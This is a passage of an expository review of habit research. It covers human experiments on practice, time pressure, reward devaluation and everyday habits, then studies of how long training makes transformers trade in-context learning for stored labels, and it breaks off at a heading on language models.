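A test without time pressure, like the one in the snack task, could fail to detect a habit if the practiced response is prepared quickly but then replaced by slower, deliberate control. Several experiments based on this idea have found effects of extended training, but many of them changed which response was correct without changing the value of the reward.

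### Swapping two keys

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Participants practised one set of symbols only until they had responded correctly to each symbol five times in a row. This took about 40 trials on average, according to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. The same people practised another set for 4,000 trials over four days.

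The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the four symbols. With no time limit, people needed about as many trials to learn the new rule after four days of practice (44) as after minimal practice (40), which suggests that the longer practice had not produced a habit.

Next, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared during the last 1.2 seconds before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people were guessing. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practised for four days often pressed the old key for a swapped symbol. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, people pressed the old key at chance level when they had little time to prepare, and less often as they had more.

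In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, participants pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points. General familiarity with the task can't explain the difference. Half the participants had already finished the four-day training when they did the minimal practice with new symbols, and they showed no sign of a habit for those symbols.

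In a second experiment, 14 other people practised for 20,000 trials over 20 days. When rushed, they pressed the old key about 10 points more often than the four-day group. With no time limit, they also needed more trials to learn the new rule (76 on average), apparently because they kept responding at the fast pace they had got used to.

The amounts of practice compared in these experiments differed far more than in most of the experiments that failed to find an effect. Four days of training included about a hundred times as many trials as the minimal practice, whereas the snack experiments compared one day of training with six times as much. Going from 4,000 trials to 20,000 had a much smaller effect than the first 4,000 did.

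### Preparing a response and making it

In Hardwick and colleagues' model, seeing a symbol prepares the old response at time $T_A$, and goal-directed control prepares the correct one at a time $T_B$, which is usually later. Both times vary from trial to trial. The correct response replaces the old one as soon as it is available. When the last tone sounds, people make whichever response is ready, and they guess if neither is. Leaving out occasional lapses, the probability of pressing the old key at time $t$ is

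$$P(\text{old}) = P(T_B > t)\,\left[P(T_A < t) + \tfrac{1}{4}P(T_A > t)\right]$$

The following invented numbers show how this produces a brief window for errors.

| Time to prepare | Old response available | New response available | Presses old key | Presses new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 450 ms | 90% | 30% | 65% | 32% |
| 900 ms | 100% | 98% | 2% | 98% |

In the last row, the symbol still makes the person prepare the old response every time, but they almost never make it, so the habit exists without being visible in behaviour. This could be why people learned the new rule so easily when they had no time limit.

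Practice can therefore increase errors in two ways. It can create the habit, so that people automatically start preparing a response when they see the symbol, or it can speed up that preparation, which leaves a longer gap before the correct response is ready. To test which explained the extra errors after 20 days, Hardwick and colleagues took the model they had fitted to the four-day group and changed only the speed of the practised response. The model then closely predicted the 20-day group's errors, so the extra 16 days may have made people more skilled without strengthening the habit.

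The model treats a habit as either present or absent. A version with a habit fitted better than one without for only one person after minimal practice, for 17 of the 22 people after four days of practice, and for all 14 after 20 days. The data could not rule out habits of intermediate strength, which would prepare the old response on only some trials.

Tests that ask people to hold back a response may miss this kind of habit, because someone can prepare a response and still not start it. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Du and Haith that compared withholding a response with switching to another one under time pressure. After one day of training, the evidence for habits was much stronger when people had to switch. Du and Haith found that heavy practice also made withholding harder, but only for associations that people had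 learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Starting a response automatically may take far more practice than preparing one.

People may also have some control over how much a prepared habit affects them. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), participants had 600 milliseconds to respond while a practised sequence of actions either served or conflicted with their goal. Models in which the habit grew with repetition fitted the data best. At least half the participants seemed to adjust the habit's influence according to whether it was useful.

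### Slower responses after devaluation

Luque, Molinero and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring habit formation through goal-directed response switching*, found an effect of training after changing a reward's value. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, explain the task and report a replication. A picture of a cookie appears between two aliens, and the participant presses a key to feed one of them. Feeding the right alien earns gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and feeding the other earns a coin worth 5. After training over three days, the experimenters announce that one reward, such as gold, is now worth nothing. When a cookie that earned gold during training appears, the participant should now feed the other alien to earn the coin.

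People in Luque's experiment had half a second to respond. Longer training did not make them choose the worthless reward more often, but it increased their switch cost, which is how much longer they took to make the new response than they had taken to make the old one during training. The switch cost was also larger when the rewards were larger and when people were under time pressure. The theory that repetition alone builds habits does not easily explain the effect of reward size, unless people had repeated the better-rewarded responses more often.

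In Michiels and colleagues' scanner experiment, 33 people saw some cookies 3.5 times as often as others during the first two days of training. The switch cost was again higher for the heavily practised cookies. They report that an independent, preregistered study has replicated the effect. In their own scans, people with more activity in the left rear putamen during training tended to have larger switch costs (r = 0.48), but this correlation was not significant after correction for the number of brain areas examined.

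A switch cost can grow even if switching takes no longer. Suppose someone takes 400 milliseconds to feed the usual alien when the cookie is lightly practised, 350 when it is heavily practised, and 450 to switch in either case. The switch costs are 50 and 100 milliseconds, but they differ only because practice made the original response faster. Practice did speed up responses in Michiels and colleagues' experiment, and the interaction they report could come from this alone. Better evidence of interference comes from an experiment by Martínez-López and colleagues, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. People with long training took longer to produce the correct new response than people with minimal training, though the experiment changed the rule rather than the value of a reward.

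### A test that lets people correct themselves

Sarah Oh and Anne Collins looked for habits without forcing people to respond at a set moment. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants moved a figure through a cross-shaped maze by pressing one of six keys at each location. One group practised for 200 trials and another for 600. Both groups then learned a second rule for a figure of a different colour, which swapped the keys for two arms of the maze.

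The test mixed the two rules at random. In the main versions, the figure's colour was visible only at the start of each trial, so participants had to remember which rule applied. They then had three seconds in the final location to press as many keys as they liked. Oh and Collins expected people to relax their control if they could correct mistakes.

They counted a press as a slip if it would have been correct under the other rule. Their habit index compares slips under the two rules:

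$$HI = \left(S_{\text{new}} - \frac{E_{\text{new}}}{2}\right) - \left(S_{\text{old}} - \frac{E_{\text{old}}}{2}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the proportion of presses that were slips and $E$ is the proportion that were other errors. Subtracting half of $E$ corrects for slips people would make by pressing at random. A positive index means people were drawn towards the more practised rule.

In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (2025), Oh and Collins report that, in the original version of the task, the index was 0.17 higher in the 600-trial group between 0.5 and 1 second (p = 0.009). Between 2.5 and 3 seconds, the difference was 0.02 and no longer detectable.

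However, most of the early difference came from people with longer training making fewer slips under the old rule (p = 0.006). They did not make reliably more slips under the new one (p = 0.154). People who know a rule better should make fewer mistakes with it, whether or not they have become inflexible. More slips under the new rule would be a clearer sign of a habit. The difference was in that direction in all six versions of the task that compared separate groups, but the evidence was weaker than for the combined index.

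Four of the seven experiments found a reliable effect of training on the index. The effect was not reliable when people could press only once, or when the same people took the test after 200 trials and again after 600. In the original version, Oh and Collins excluded 55 per cent of the 200-trial group and 41 per cent of the 600-trial group from the analysis, for reasons such as pressing keys indiscriminately or failing to learn the second rule. The remaining members of the two groups may therefore have differed in more than their amount of practice. In a version that penalised wrong answers, fewer people were excluded, about 30 per cent, and the effect was slightly weaker.

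### Practice in daily life

In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), Rani Gera, Segev Barak and Tom Schonberg trained people outside the laboratory with a phone app. They analysed data from 133 participants, who could open the app at any time to dig for gold on a distant planet. Each visit took 8 to 10 seconds and cost one unit of gold. About one visit in three yielded 15 units, which the experimenters later exchanged for money. The median participant opened the app about 54 times a day.

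One group saw a message on the third day that the gold warehouse was full, and two other groups saw it on the tenth. For the rest of that day, visits cost gold and earned nothing. On the days before and after, a message said the warehouse was only half full. One of the ten-day groups received extra half-full messages early in training, to match the timing of the three-day group's messages.

The coefficients of the statistical model imply the following numbers of visits after the message for a typical participant.

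| Training before devaluation | Visits on the day before | Visits with a full warehouse | Proportion remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 43 | 5 | 12% |
| About 10 days | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| About 10 days, with extra messages | 19 | 5 | 28% |

After longer training, people kept making about twice the proportion of their visits (p = 0.007 and p = 0.002 for the two groups). But they still gave up more than 70 per cent of them, and the number of worthless visits was similar in all three groups. Much of the effect comes from the ten-day groups having made fewer visits to begin with. If everyone made a few visits out of curiosity, or to be sure of meeting the app's daily minimum of five, those visits would be a larger share of the ten-day groups' smaller totals.

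The effect also depended on the analysis. The preregistered model fitted the data poorly, so Gera, Barak and Schonberg replaced it with one that predicted them better. Their preregistered score for each individual, on which 1 means fully goal-directed and values near 0 mean habitual, averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training (p = 0.87). An exploratory analysis found one cluster of mostly goal-directed people after short training and two clusters after long training, one of which looked habitual. If longer training did produce habits, it may have done so in only some people.

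A separate check makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. When people had five seconds to collect gold at a cost, they collected less if the warehouse was full, and this reduction did not differ reliably between the groups.

### Changing the rule or changing the value

Hardwick's participants still wanted to press the correct key. They may have pressed the old one because their memory of the old rule interfered with recalling the new one in time. The old rule still worked for half the symbols, so someone who couldn't recall the new one would do better to use the old rule than to guess. Oh and Collins's computational model similarly mixes the values people learned under the two rules and shifts the balance towards the correct rule as time passes. Oh and Collins suggest that habits might be goal-directed uses of overtrained behaviour.

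It is still reasonable to call the old-key presses habits in one sense, because the symbol prompted a practised response that no longer achieved what the person wanted, and did so faster than the person could apply the new rule. But the experimenters never changed what a correct response was worth, so these errors don't show insensitivity to devaluation.

| Study | Training compared | What changed at test | Did longer training have an effect? |
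|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwick and colleagues | About 40, 4,000 or 20,000 trials | Rule | Yes, more old responses under time pressure |
| Luque and colleagues | Shorter or longer, over three days | Value | Yes, on response times |
| Michiels and colleagues | 3.5 times as much for some cookies | Value | Yes, on switch cost |
| *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* | 200 or 600 trials | Rule | Yes, in four of seven experiments |
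| *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* | About 3 or 10 days | Value | Yes, on the proportion of visits kept up |

Rafei and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly. Two groups, of 29 and 28 people, had the same training, 1,440 trials over six days. They chose whether to phone each of four organisations or cycle there, to earn points and pictures of faces or landscapes. The first group then learned that the character they were playing was bored with one type of picture, so they should stop responding for it. The second group learned that the correct response had switched for two of the organisations. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

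After the rule changed, people made the old response 28 percentage points less often when they had the most time to respond than when they had the least, much as Hardwick had found. After devaluation, time made little difference. Even with the least time, people withheld their response to the devalued picture on about 83 per cent of trials. Presses for that picture rose slightly when people had more time, mainly because two participants did the opposite of what they were told. When Rafei and colleagues adjusted for how often people responded for the picture that kept its value, sensitivity to devaluation improved with time, but far less than performance improved after the rule change.

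This supports the objection that remapping and devaluation measure different things, although one group also had to switch a response while the other had to withhold it. Rushed participants sometimes failed to respond even for the picture they still wanted, so time pressure can make people look goal-directed by making them cautious. The experiment also does not show that practice caused the errors, because everyone had the same amount of training.

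Some action slips appear after very little training. Wood and Mitchell, in *Action Slips* (2025), taught students to move a joystick one way for jellybeans when the screen was green and the other way for Pringles when it was blue. In the test, a picture showed which food was available, and the screen colour was then only a signal to move. People made more mistakes when the colour had previously signalled the opposite movement. This happened after both 24 and 240 training trials, with no detectable difference between the groups (p = 0.32). In another experiment, a cross marked the food that was now worthless, and colour had no reliable effect (p = 0.078). Wood and Mitchell excluded anyone who scored below 80 per cent in the test, which may have removed some of the most habitual people along with those who had misunderstood the instructions.

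Insensitivity to value may even be lower when skill is higher. *Two facets of automaticity* measured how fluently people performed an action and how they responded to devaluation, and reported an inverse relationship between fluency and insensitivity to devaluation.

Different measures of habit don't agree well within individuals either. Rafei and colleagues report that Martínez-López and colleagues found no correlation between people's errors after remapping and their switch costs. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, participants did six tasks, including versions of Luque's task and the snack task. The results gave no evidence that the tasks measured a shared tendency to form habits, or that people's results were related to the habits they reported in everyday life.

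## Everyday habits that persist after intentions change

Laboratory participants practise a response for a few weeks at most, and experimenters who then devalued the reward have mostly found no effect of longer training. People can practise everyday habits for years, often in the same kitchen or on the same route to work. If practice makes people's behaviour insensitive to its outcome, these habits are a good place to look for the effect. But researchers can't assign existing habits at random and have no count of past repetitions, so they have to estimate how strong each person's habit already is.

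### Measuring a habit outside the laboratory

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, proposed that the cue for an everyday habit can be a place, a person who is usually there, or the action that normally comes just before it.

In 1998 Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood introduced a measure that combines how often someone performs an action with how stable the setting is. Someone who eats crisps every evening in front of the television scores higher than someone who eats them as often in different places. A high score doesn't show that the action is automatic, since a doctor may make the same careful decision in the same room every morning. The measure also depends on people's memory of what they did. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which people's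 reports of their digital media use correlated at only 0.38 with logs of that use.

Most studies of health habits instead rely on people's reports of how automatic an action feels. The usual questionnaire has 12 statements. Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015), in *Do habits always override intentions*, used a version with four, including "I do without thinking" and "I start doing before I realize I'm doing it". But people may not notice what they do automatically, which makes it hard to report. They also tend to overlook habits when they explain their own behaviour. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, habit strength predicted students' coffee drinking at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but the students emphasised the inner states when they explained it.

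Diary studies ask people several times a day what they are doing, so they rely less on memory. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, concluded from such diaries that much everyday action is habitual repetition. But the answers are still self-reports, and asking whether an action is automatic may make people think about it. People are probably also more likely to miss a prompt while driving than while watching television.

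Sensors avoid self-report altogether. Buyalskaya and colleagues used check-in records from a chain of gyms and data from radio tags that detected whether hospital staff washed their hands. They fitted a separate model to each person:

$$P(Y_t = 1) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 + S_t\beta_1}}{1 + e^{\beta_0 + S_t\beta_1}}$$

For a gym member, $Y_t$ is 1 if the person went on day $t$, and $S_t$ describes the context, such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. The coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ reflect how often that person goes and how strongly each part of the context predicts a visit. The researchers fitted the model to about 85 per cent of each person's record and tested it on the rest. The better the model predicted a person's behaviour, the more habitual they considered that person.

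However, predictable behaviour isn't always automatic. Someone who attends a class every Tuesday is easy to predict, even if they decide each week whether to go. The method also works poorly when someone nearly always does the same thing, so the researchers left out staff who washed their hands on more than 80 per cent of occasions, some of whom may have had the strongest habits.

### Stale popcorn at the cinema

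The best-known everyday version of a devaluation test used popcorn. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Some boxes held hour-old popcorn, and others held stale, week-old popcorn. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. The experimenters weighed the boxes before and after, then asked people how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

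In a second experiment, all 89 participants sat in the cinema, but the popcorn box had a handle that kept one hand occupied, so about half had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale and the share they ate when it was fresh. The estimates for weak and strong habits are for people one standard deviation below and above average habit strength.

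| Situation | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, cinema | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Experiment 1, meeting room | −11 | −17 | −23 |
| Experiment 2, usual hand | −12 | −1 | +9 |
| Experiment 2, other hand | 0 | −6 | −13 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but when they ate with their usual hand in the cinema, they did not eat reliably less of it than of fresh popcorn. They did eat less of it in the meeting room, and probably also with the other hand (p = 0.063). Similarly, the overtrained rats became goal-directed again in a different box.

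Unlike participants in an extinction test, these people tasted the devalued food throughout and could have learned to stop, so their persistence is in one way more striking. But the devaluation was mild, since people in the first experiment rated the stale popcorn 2.7 on a seven-point scale and the fresh popcorn 3.6.

The first experiment is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. For people with strong habits, staleness reduced eating by 13 points more in the meeting room than in the cinema, but the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 10 points either way. Much of the overall pattern came from people with weak habits. Staleness affected their eating more in the cinema than in the meeting room, which habit theory doesn't predict. Neal and colleagues also recruited the two groups differently, one at the cinema and the other through flyers.

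The second experiment provides better evidence because the experimenters randomly assigned, by session, which hand people ate with. Switching hands changed the effect of staleness on people with strong habits by about 22 points, roughly two and a half times the standard error. But the predicted interaction was no longer significant in either experiment once the analysis controlled for how much people liked the popcorn (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13). Because habit strength was measured by a single question about frequency, the results can't show that practice caused the insensitivity to staleness.

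### When intentions change

In most studies of everyday habits, researchers ask people what they intend to do and later check what they did, rather than devaluing an outcome. In their 1998 meta-analysis, Ouellette and Wood found that intentions and similar motives predicted later behaviour when people had no strong habit, but had limited predictive power when they did.

Because correlations can't show what happens when an intention changes, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006 in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Behaviour changed less when circumstances favoured habits. But people also fail to act on new intentions because they forget or lack the opportunity. The experiments that differed in how much they favoured habits also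 differed in other ways.

Many studies test the role of habit by checking whether intentions predict behaviour less well as habits get stronger. In an earlier review of diet and exercise, eight of nine such tests found this pattern. Gardner and colleagues objected that these tests rarely involve a real conflict between habit and intention. The tests usually measure a habit and an intention for the same action, such as driving to work and intending to drive to work. Someone with a strong driving habit and a weak intention to drive may not care how they get there, rather than being determined to take the bus.

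To test what happens when habits and intentions conflict, researchers asked 239 adults how automatically they ate unhealthy snacks and how strongly they intended to avoid them. Two weeks later, the participants reported what they had eaten. People with stronger habits ate more snacks, and people with stronger intentions ate fewer. If habits override intentions, the intention to avoid snacks should have mattered less to people with strong habits. It mattered slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

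One null result isn't decisive. The study added up snacks over two weeks, so it couldn't show whether habits overrode intentions on particular occasions, such as late at night. Its sample size was chosen to detect the combined effect of all the predictors, and an interaction between two of them is usually harder to detect. But other studies have had similar results. In their 2024 review, *What is habit and how can it be used*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues report that habits can persist against opposing intentions in the laboratory, but that observational studies often fail to find this. They suggest that a strong and stable intention may override a habit in the long run.

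Tiredness may affect whether people follow their habits or their intentions. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe a study in which people tired themselves mentally by using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks such as answering the phone. On those days they performed more of their habitual actions, both those that helped them reach their goals and those that got in the way. In the popcorn experiment, by contrast, using the non-dominant hand disrupted the habit, presumably because people had to use that hand for the habitual action itself.

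### When circumstances change

In a 2005 study, Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt studied students who were moving to a new university. They reported that students with strong exercise habits kept exercising, whatever their intentions, if the setting was similar at both universities, such as an indoor track. If the setting changed, only those with strong intentions to exercise kept going. The same happened with watching television. Changes in the setting were unrelated to changes in intentions, so a loss of motivation probably doesn't explain why some students stopped.

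However, a move changes more than the cues. The new gym may be further away or more crowded, and only people who really want to exercise will put up with that. Buyalskaya and colleagues say it is still unclear whether moves disrupt habits by removing cues or by making the behavior easier or harder.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a meaningless abstract image as the cue. In an online task, hungry participants learned to choose carrots when they saw the image, and some trained for much longer than others. They then chose between carrots and M&Ms. People with long training were more likely to stick with carrots when the image was present than when it wasn't. Those with short training tended to choose M&Ms either way. The image didn't make carrots easier or harder to choose, so this is better evidence that a cue can prompt a practised choice. But the carrots never lost their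 value, so the experiment didn't test sensitivity to devaluation.

If moving home weakens old habits, it should also make people easier to persuade. Wood and colleagues report that a programme to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour affected recent movers more than long-term residents, even after researchers controlled for environmental values and intentions.

### How long everyday habits take to form

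The popular figure of 21 days comes from a self-help book. The most influential research estimate comes from a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, in which people chose a new eating, drinking or exercise behaviour and rated its automaticity daily for 12 weeks. The researchers fitted each person's ratings with a curve of the form

$$y = a - b\,e^{-ct}$$

where $y$ is automaticity on day $t$, $a$ is the level at which it stops rising, $b$ is how far below that level it started, and $c$ is how quickly it approaches it. They counted a habit as formed when it reached 95 per cent of $a$. The median time was 66 days. For a habit that starts from nothing, that implies a $c$ of about 0.045, so automaticity would be halfway to its final level after only 15 days.

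The range was 18 to 254 days, but the study lasted only 84, so the longest times are projections from the curve. Buyalskaya and colleagues note that the researchers could fit the curve to only 62 of 82 people, and that it fitted well for 39 of them. The definition is also relative to each person, so someone whose automaticity levels off at a low score counts as having formed a habit even if the action still takes deliberate effort.

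Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of new health habits, with 2,601 participants. People's habit scores rose by an average of 0.69 standard deviations, but 11 of the studies had a high risk of bias, and only four reported how long a habit took to form. The table compares three of those four with the gym and handwashing records.

| Study | Behaviour | Measure of habit | Typical time |
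|---|---|---|---|
| Lally and colleagues | Eating, drinking or exercise | Self-reported automaticity | 66 days (median) |
| Keller and colleagues | Healthy eating | Self-reported automaticity | 59 days (median) |
| Fournier and colleagues | Stretching | Self-reported automaticity | 106 days in the morning, 154 in the evening (means) |
| Buyalskaya and colleagues | Going to the gym | Predictability from context | About six months |
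| Buyalskaya and colleagues | Handwashing in hospital | Predictability from context | A few weeks |

Only 23 per cent of Keller's participants reached the threshold, so the 59-day figure applies only to them. Fournier's study followed its students for 90 days, so both of its averages fall after the study ended.

The sensor estimates come from *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), which measured how long each person's behaviour took to reach its most predictable level. Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports a sample of more than 30,000 gym-goers and 3,000 hospital workers. Some of the hospital workers may have had a handwashing habit before they started wearing the tags, which would make habit formation look faster than it is. Handwashing also offers many more chances to practise each day than going to the gym.

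None of these times show when behaviour becomes insensitive to its outcome. The gym study came closest to testing this. Members whose visits were more predictable responded less to a programme that rewarded extra visits, and the researchers compared this to insensitivity to devaluation. But the programme made going to the gym more rewarding, not less, and people who already went regularly had less room to go more often. When Buyalskaya and colleagues looked at natural changes in the rewards for these behaviours, they found no evidence of insensitivity.

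A smooth curve may not describe most people. McAlpine, Liddelow and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation*, followed 41 Americans who wanted to exercise more during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Another 50 signed up but dropped out or answered too few surveys to be included. Each participant chose a cue for exercising and reported on it every two days for 12 weeks. Average automaticity rose from 2.8 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale, but people varied so much that neither a straight line nor a curve like Lally's fitted well. According to McAlpine and colleagues, no one had directly replicated Lally's model.

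### How much of daily life is habitual

Estimates of how much people do out of habit depend on whether researchers look at how an action starts or how it is carried out. Someone may step into the shower automatically on waking, which researchers call habitual instigation, or decide to take a shower and then wash without thinking about it, which they call habitual execution.

In *How habitual is everyday life*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia to report, six times a day for a week, what they were doing and how far it was habitual and intentional. Participants reported that they had started 65 per cent of the actions out of habit and were carrying out 88 per cent habitually. They also described 76 per cent as in line with their intentions.

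Habits and intentions overlap a good deal. *Nearly 90% of Daily Actions Are Performed Automatically, Study Finds*, from Particle.news, reports that 46 per cent of actions were both habitual and intentional. If "habitual" here refers to how an action started, only about 19 per cent of all actions were habits that didn't match an intention. People may have had no particular intention about some of these, rather than trying to avoid them.

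This agreement is to be expected, because people usually repeat an action often enough to form a habit only if they want to do it. Wood and colleagues give the example of fastening a seatbelt, which serves the goal of staying safe. A driver may not think of safety, even unconsciously, each time, but watching the driver can't show whether the goal still plays a part. A researcher would need a situation in which the habit and the goal call for different actions, which the popcorn experiment tried to create.

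### Whether a habit serves another goal

Some psychologists doubt that even these conflicts show behaviour without a goal. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020), Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that habits do respond to changes in an action's consequences, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to them when the action is routine. They suggest that if a habit continues long after its original goal has gone, it has probably become attached to a different one.

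De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, applies similar reasoning to the popcorn experiment. For people who always eat popcorn at the cinema, a film may feel incomplete without it, so they put up with the taste. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* lists other desires that eating popcorn can satisfy, including the desire for its feel and smell and the wish to pass the time. These desires can remain when one aspect of the food loses its appeal.

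Wood and colleagues reply that, if so, regular popcorn eaters would have said they liked the stale popcorn more than other people did, and they didn't. But the question was about how good the popcorn was, and someone can think it tastes bad and still want something to eat during a film. One result from the second experiment supports De Houwer. People with stronger habits were more likely to choose abstract descriptions of eating popcorn, and one of the options was "part of the movie experience".

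The effect of switching hands is harder to explain with De Houwer's account. People who ate with the other hand were still at the cinema with a box of popcorn, so the experience should have been just as complete. The account could explain it with the further assumption that eating had become more awkward and bad popcorn was no longer worth the effort.

Wood and colleagues object more broadly that nobody could disprove the goal-driven view, because someone can always propose another goal, however many an experiment rules out. De Houwer partly agrees, and writes that researchers should call the behaviour habitual if further studies fail to support the alternative goal.

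Researchers have also looked for goals that people might not be aware of. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *How do habits guide behavior*, flashed words at runners too briefly for them to notice. Frequent runners recognised words such as "jogging" faster after seeing the name of a place where they usually ran, but not after seeing their own reasons for running. Occasional runners did respond faster after seeing their reasons. This suggests that practice strengthens the link between a place and the thought of running, but it does not show that the thought alone makes anyone run.

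*Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on the paper by Wood and colleagues, argues that they dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily. It also disputes their reanalysis of earlier data on action slips and maintains that a more detailed analysis supports a goal-directed explanation. The two sides could at least agree on a test for the popcorn experiment, in which researchers would give regular popcorn eaters another snack they enjoy along with the stale popcorn. If people eat popcorn to complete the experience or pass the time, they should switch to the better snack, but if the cinema triggers a habit, some should keep reaching for the popcorn.

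## What long training does to flexible behaviour in neural networks

Researchers who study everyday habits rarely know how often someone has repeated an action. With a neural network, researchers can count every training step, save copies along the way and give each copy the same test. They can also compare a network with an identical copy that didn't have the experience under study, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Several experiments of this kind have found that long training changes how a network arrives at its answers. In some, it replaced flexible answers with stored ones, and in others it replaced memorised answers with a general rule.

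### Stored and flexible answers

A network's output depends on its current input and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights can store an answer by tying it to a particular item in the input, whatever else the input contains. With in-context learning, the network instead works out an answer from examples in the input, without any change to its weights. A third possibility is internal search, in which the network represents future actions and their consequences before it acts.

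All three depend on the weights, which also hold the procedures for using examples or searching. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the information in the input. Suppose a network learned in training that a symbol has the label 24, but the input now gives it the label 25. The network will answer 25 if it uses the input and 24 if it uses the stored label. The weights stay fixed during the test so the network can't learn from the results. Withholding rewards in an extinction test serves the same purpose.

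This is closer to Hardwick's experiment with swapped keys than to devaluation, because it changes which answer is correct but not what a correct answer is worth. A stored answer is therefore only partly like a habit.

### From examples in the input to stored labels

The closest parallel to overtraining comes from Singh, Chan and colleagues' *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label handwritten characters. The standard version used 1,600 characters, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight labelled drawings and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and another three showed one other character.

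Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed either by finding the matching character among the eight examples or by memorising all 1,600 labels. One test assigned characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the network could answer correctly only by using the examples. Another left the matching character out of the examples, so the network needed the labels it had memorised.

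Most runs lasted up to 50 million training steps, a hundred times as many as in the earlier study they built on. The networks first became good at using the examples, then gradually lost this ability while their accuracy with stored labels slowly rose. Their error on the training task kept falling, so someone tracking only that error wouldn't have noticed the decline.

The experimenters then varied the data and the network, with two runs for each setting.

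| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each character, up to 20 | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Later peak, slower decline |
| A few characters extremely common | Never appeared |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
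| A moderate penalty on large weights | No decline within the length of the experiment |
| A very strong penalty on large weights | Decline returned |

The effect of more characters may come from reduced repetition. With 12,800 characters instead of 1,600, the network trains on each character and its label an eighth as often in the same number of steps.

### What the network does after the change

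Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the change in a two-layer network, small enough to analyse in detail. Each sequence had two labelled drawings and a third to label. In one test, the researchers swapped the two examples' labels. Early in training, the network mostly gave the label from the current examples, but by the end it gave the label it had learned in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance between them shifted.

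The network's final strategy still used the two labels in the input. It picked the one it had learned to associate with the character, and it did little better than chance when the correct label was missing.

The parts of the network that copied a label to the output changed little after they had formed, but the first layer stopped linking each label to the drawing before it. When the experimenters froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing too.

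Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a change in ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a change in disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. The overtrained rats that became goal-directed again after an unexpected meal had kept their knowledge of the lever, so their disposition had changed. The small transformer seems to have lost an ability, because it also failed when random labels made the examples its only guide. Part of the mechanism survived, though. A new network given the late second-layer weights learned to use examples much faster than one starting from scratch.

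The experimenters also found a way to prevent the loss. Normally the matching example was a different drawing of the same character, so the match was imperfect, whereas the stored label never varied. When they made the example identical to the drawing in question, in-context learning persisted, and it also showed no sign of declining in a larger, 12-layer network. This resembles Daw and colleagues' theory of habits, in which planning keeps a fixed amount of error while the cached estimate goes on improving. The identical example removed the error from the flexible strategy, so switching to stored labels no longer gave the network an advantage.

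The network's design also affects how much in-context learning remains after long training. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same rise and decline on the character task. They compared an ordinary 12-layer network with one that applied four layers three times and one that grew from four layers to 12 during training. Both alternatives kept more in-context learning than the ordinary network but were less accurate with stored labels. The grown network performed about as well on both measures as an ordinary four-layer network, so its shallow start may explain the result better than the reuse of its layers.

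### Evidence from language models

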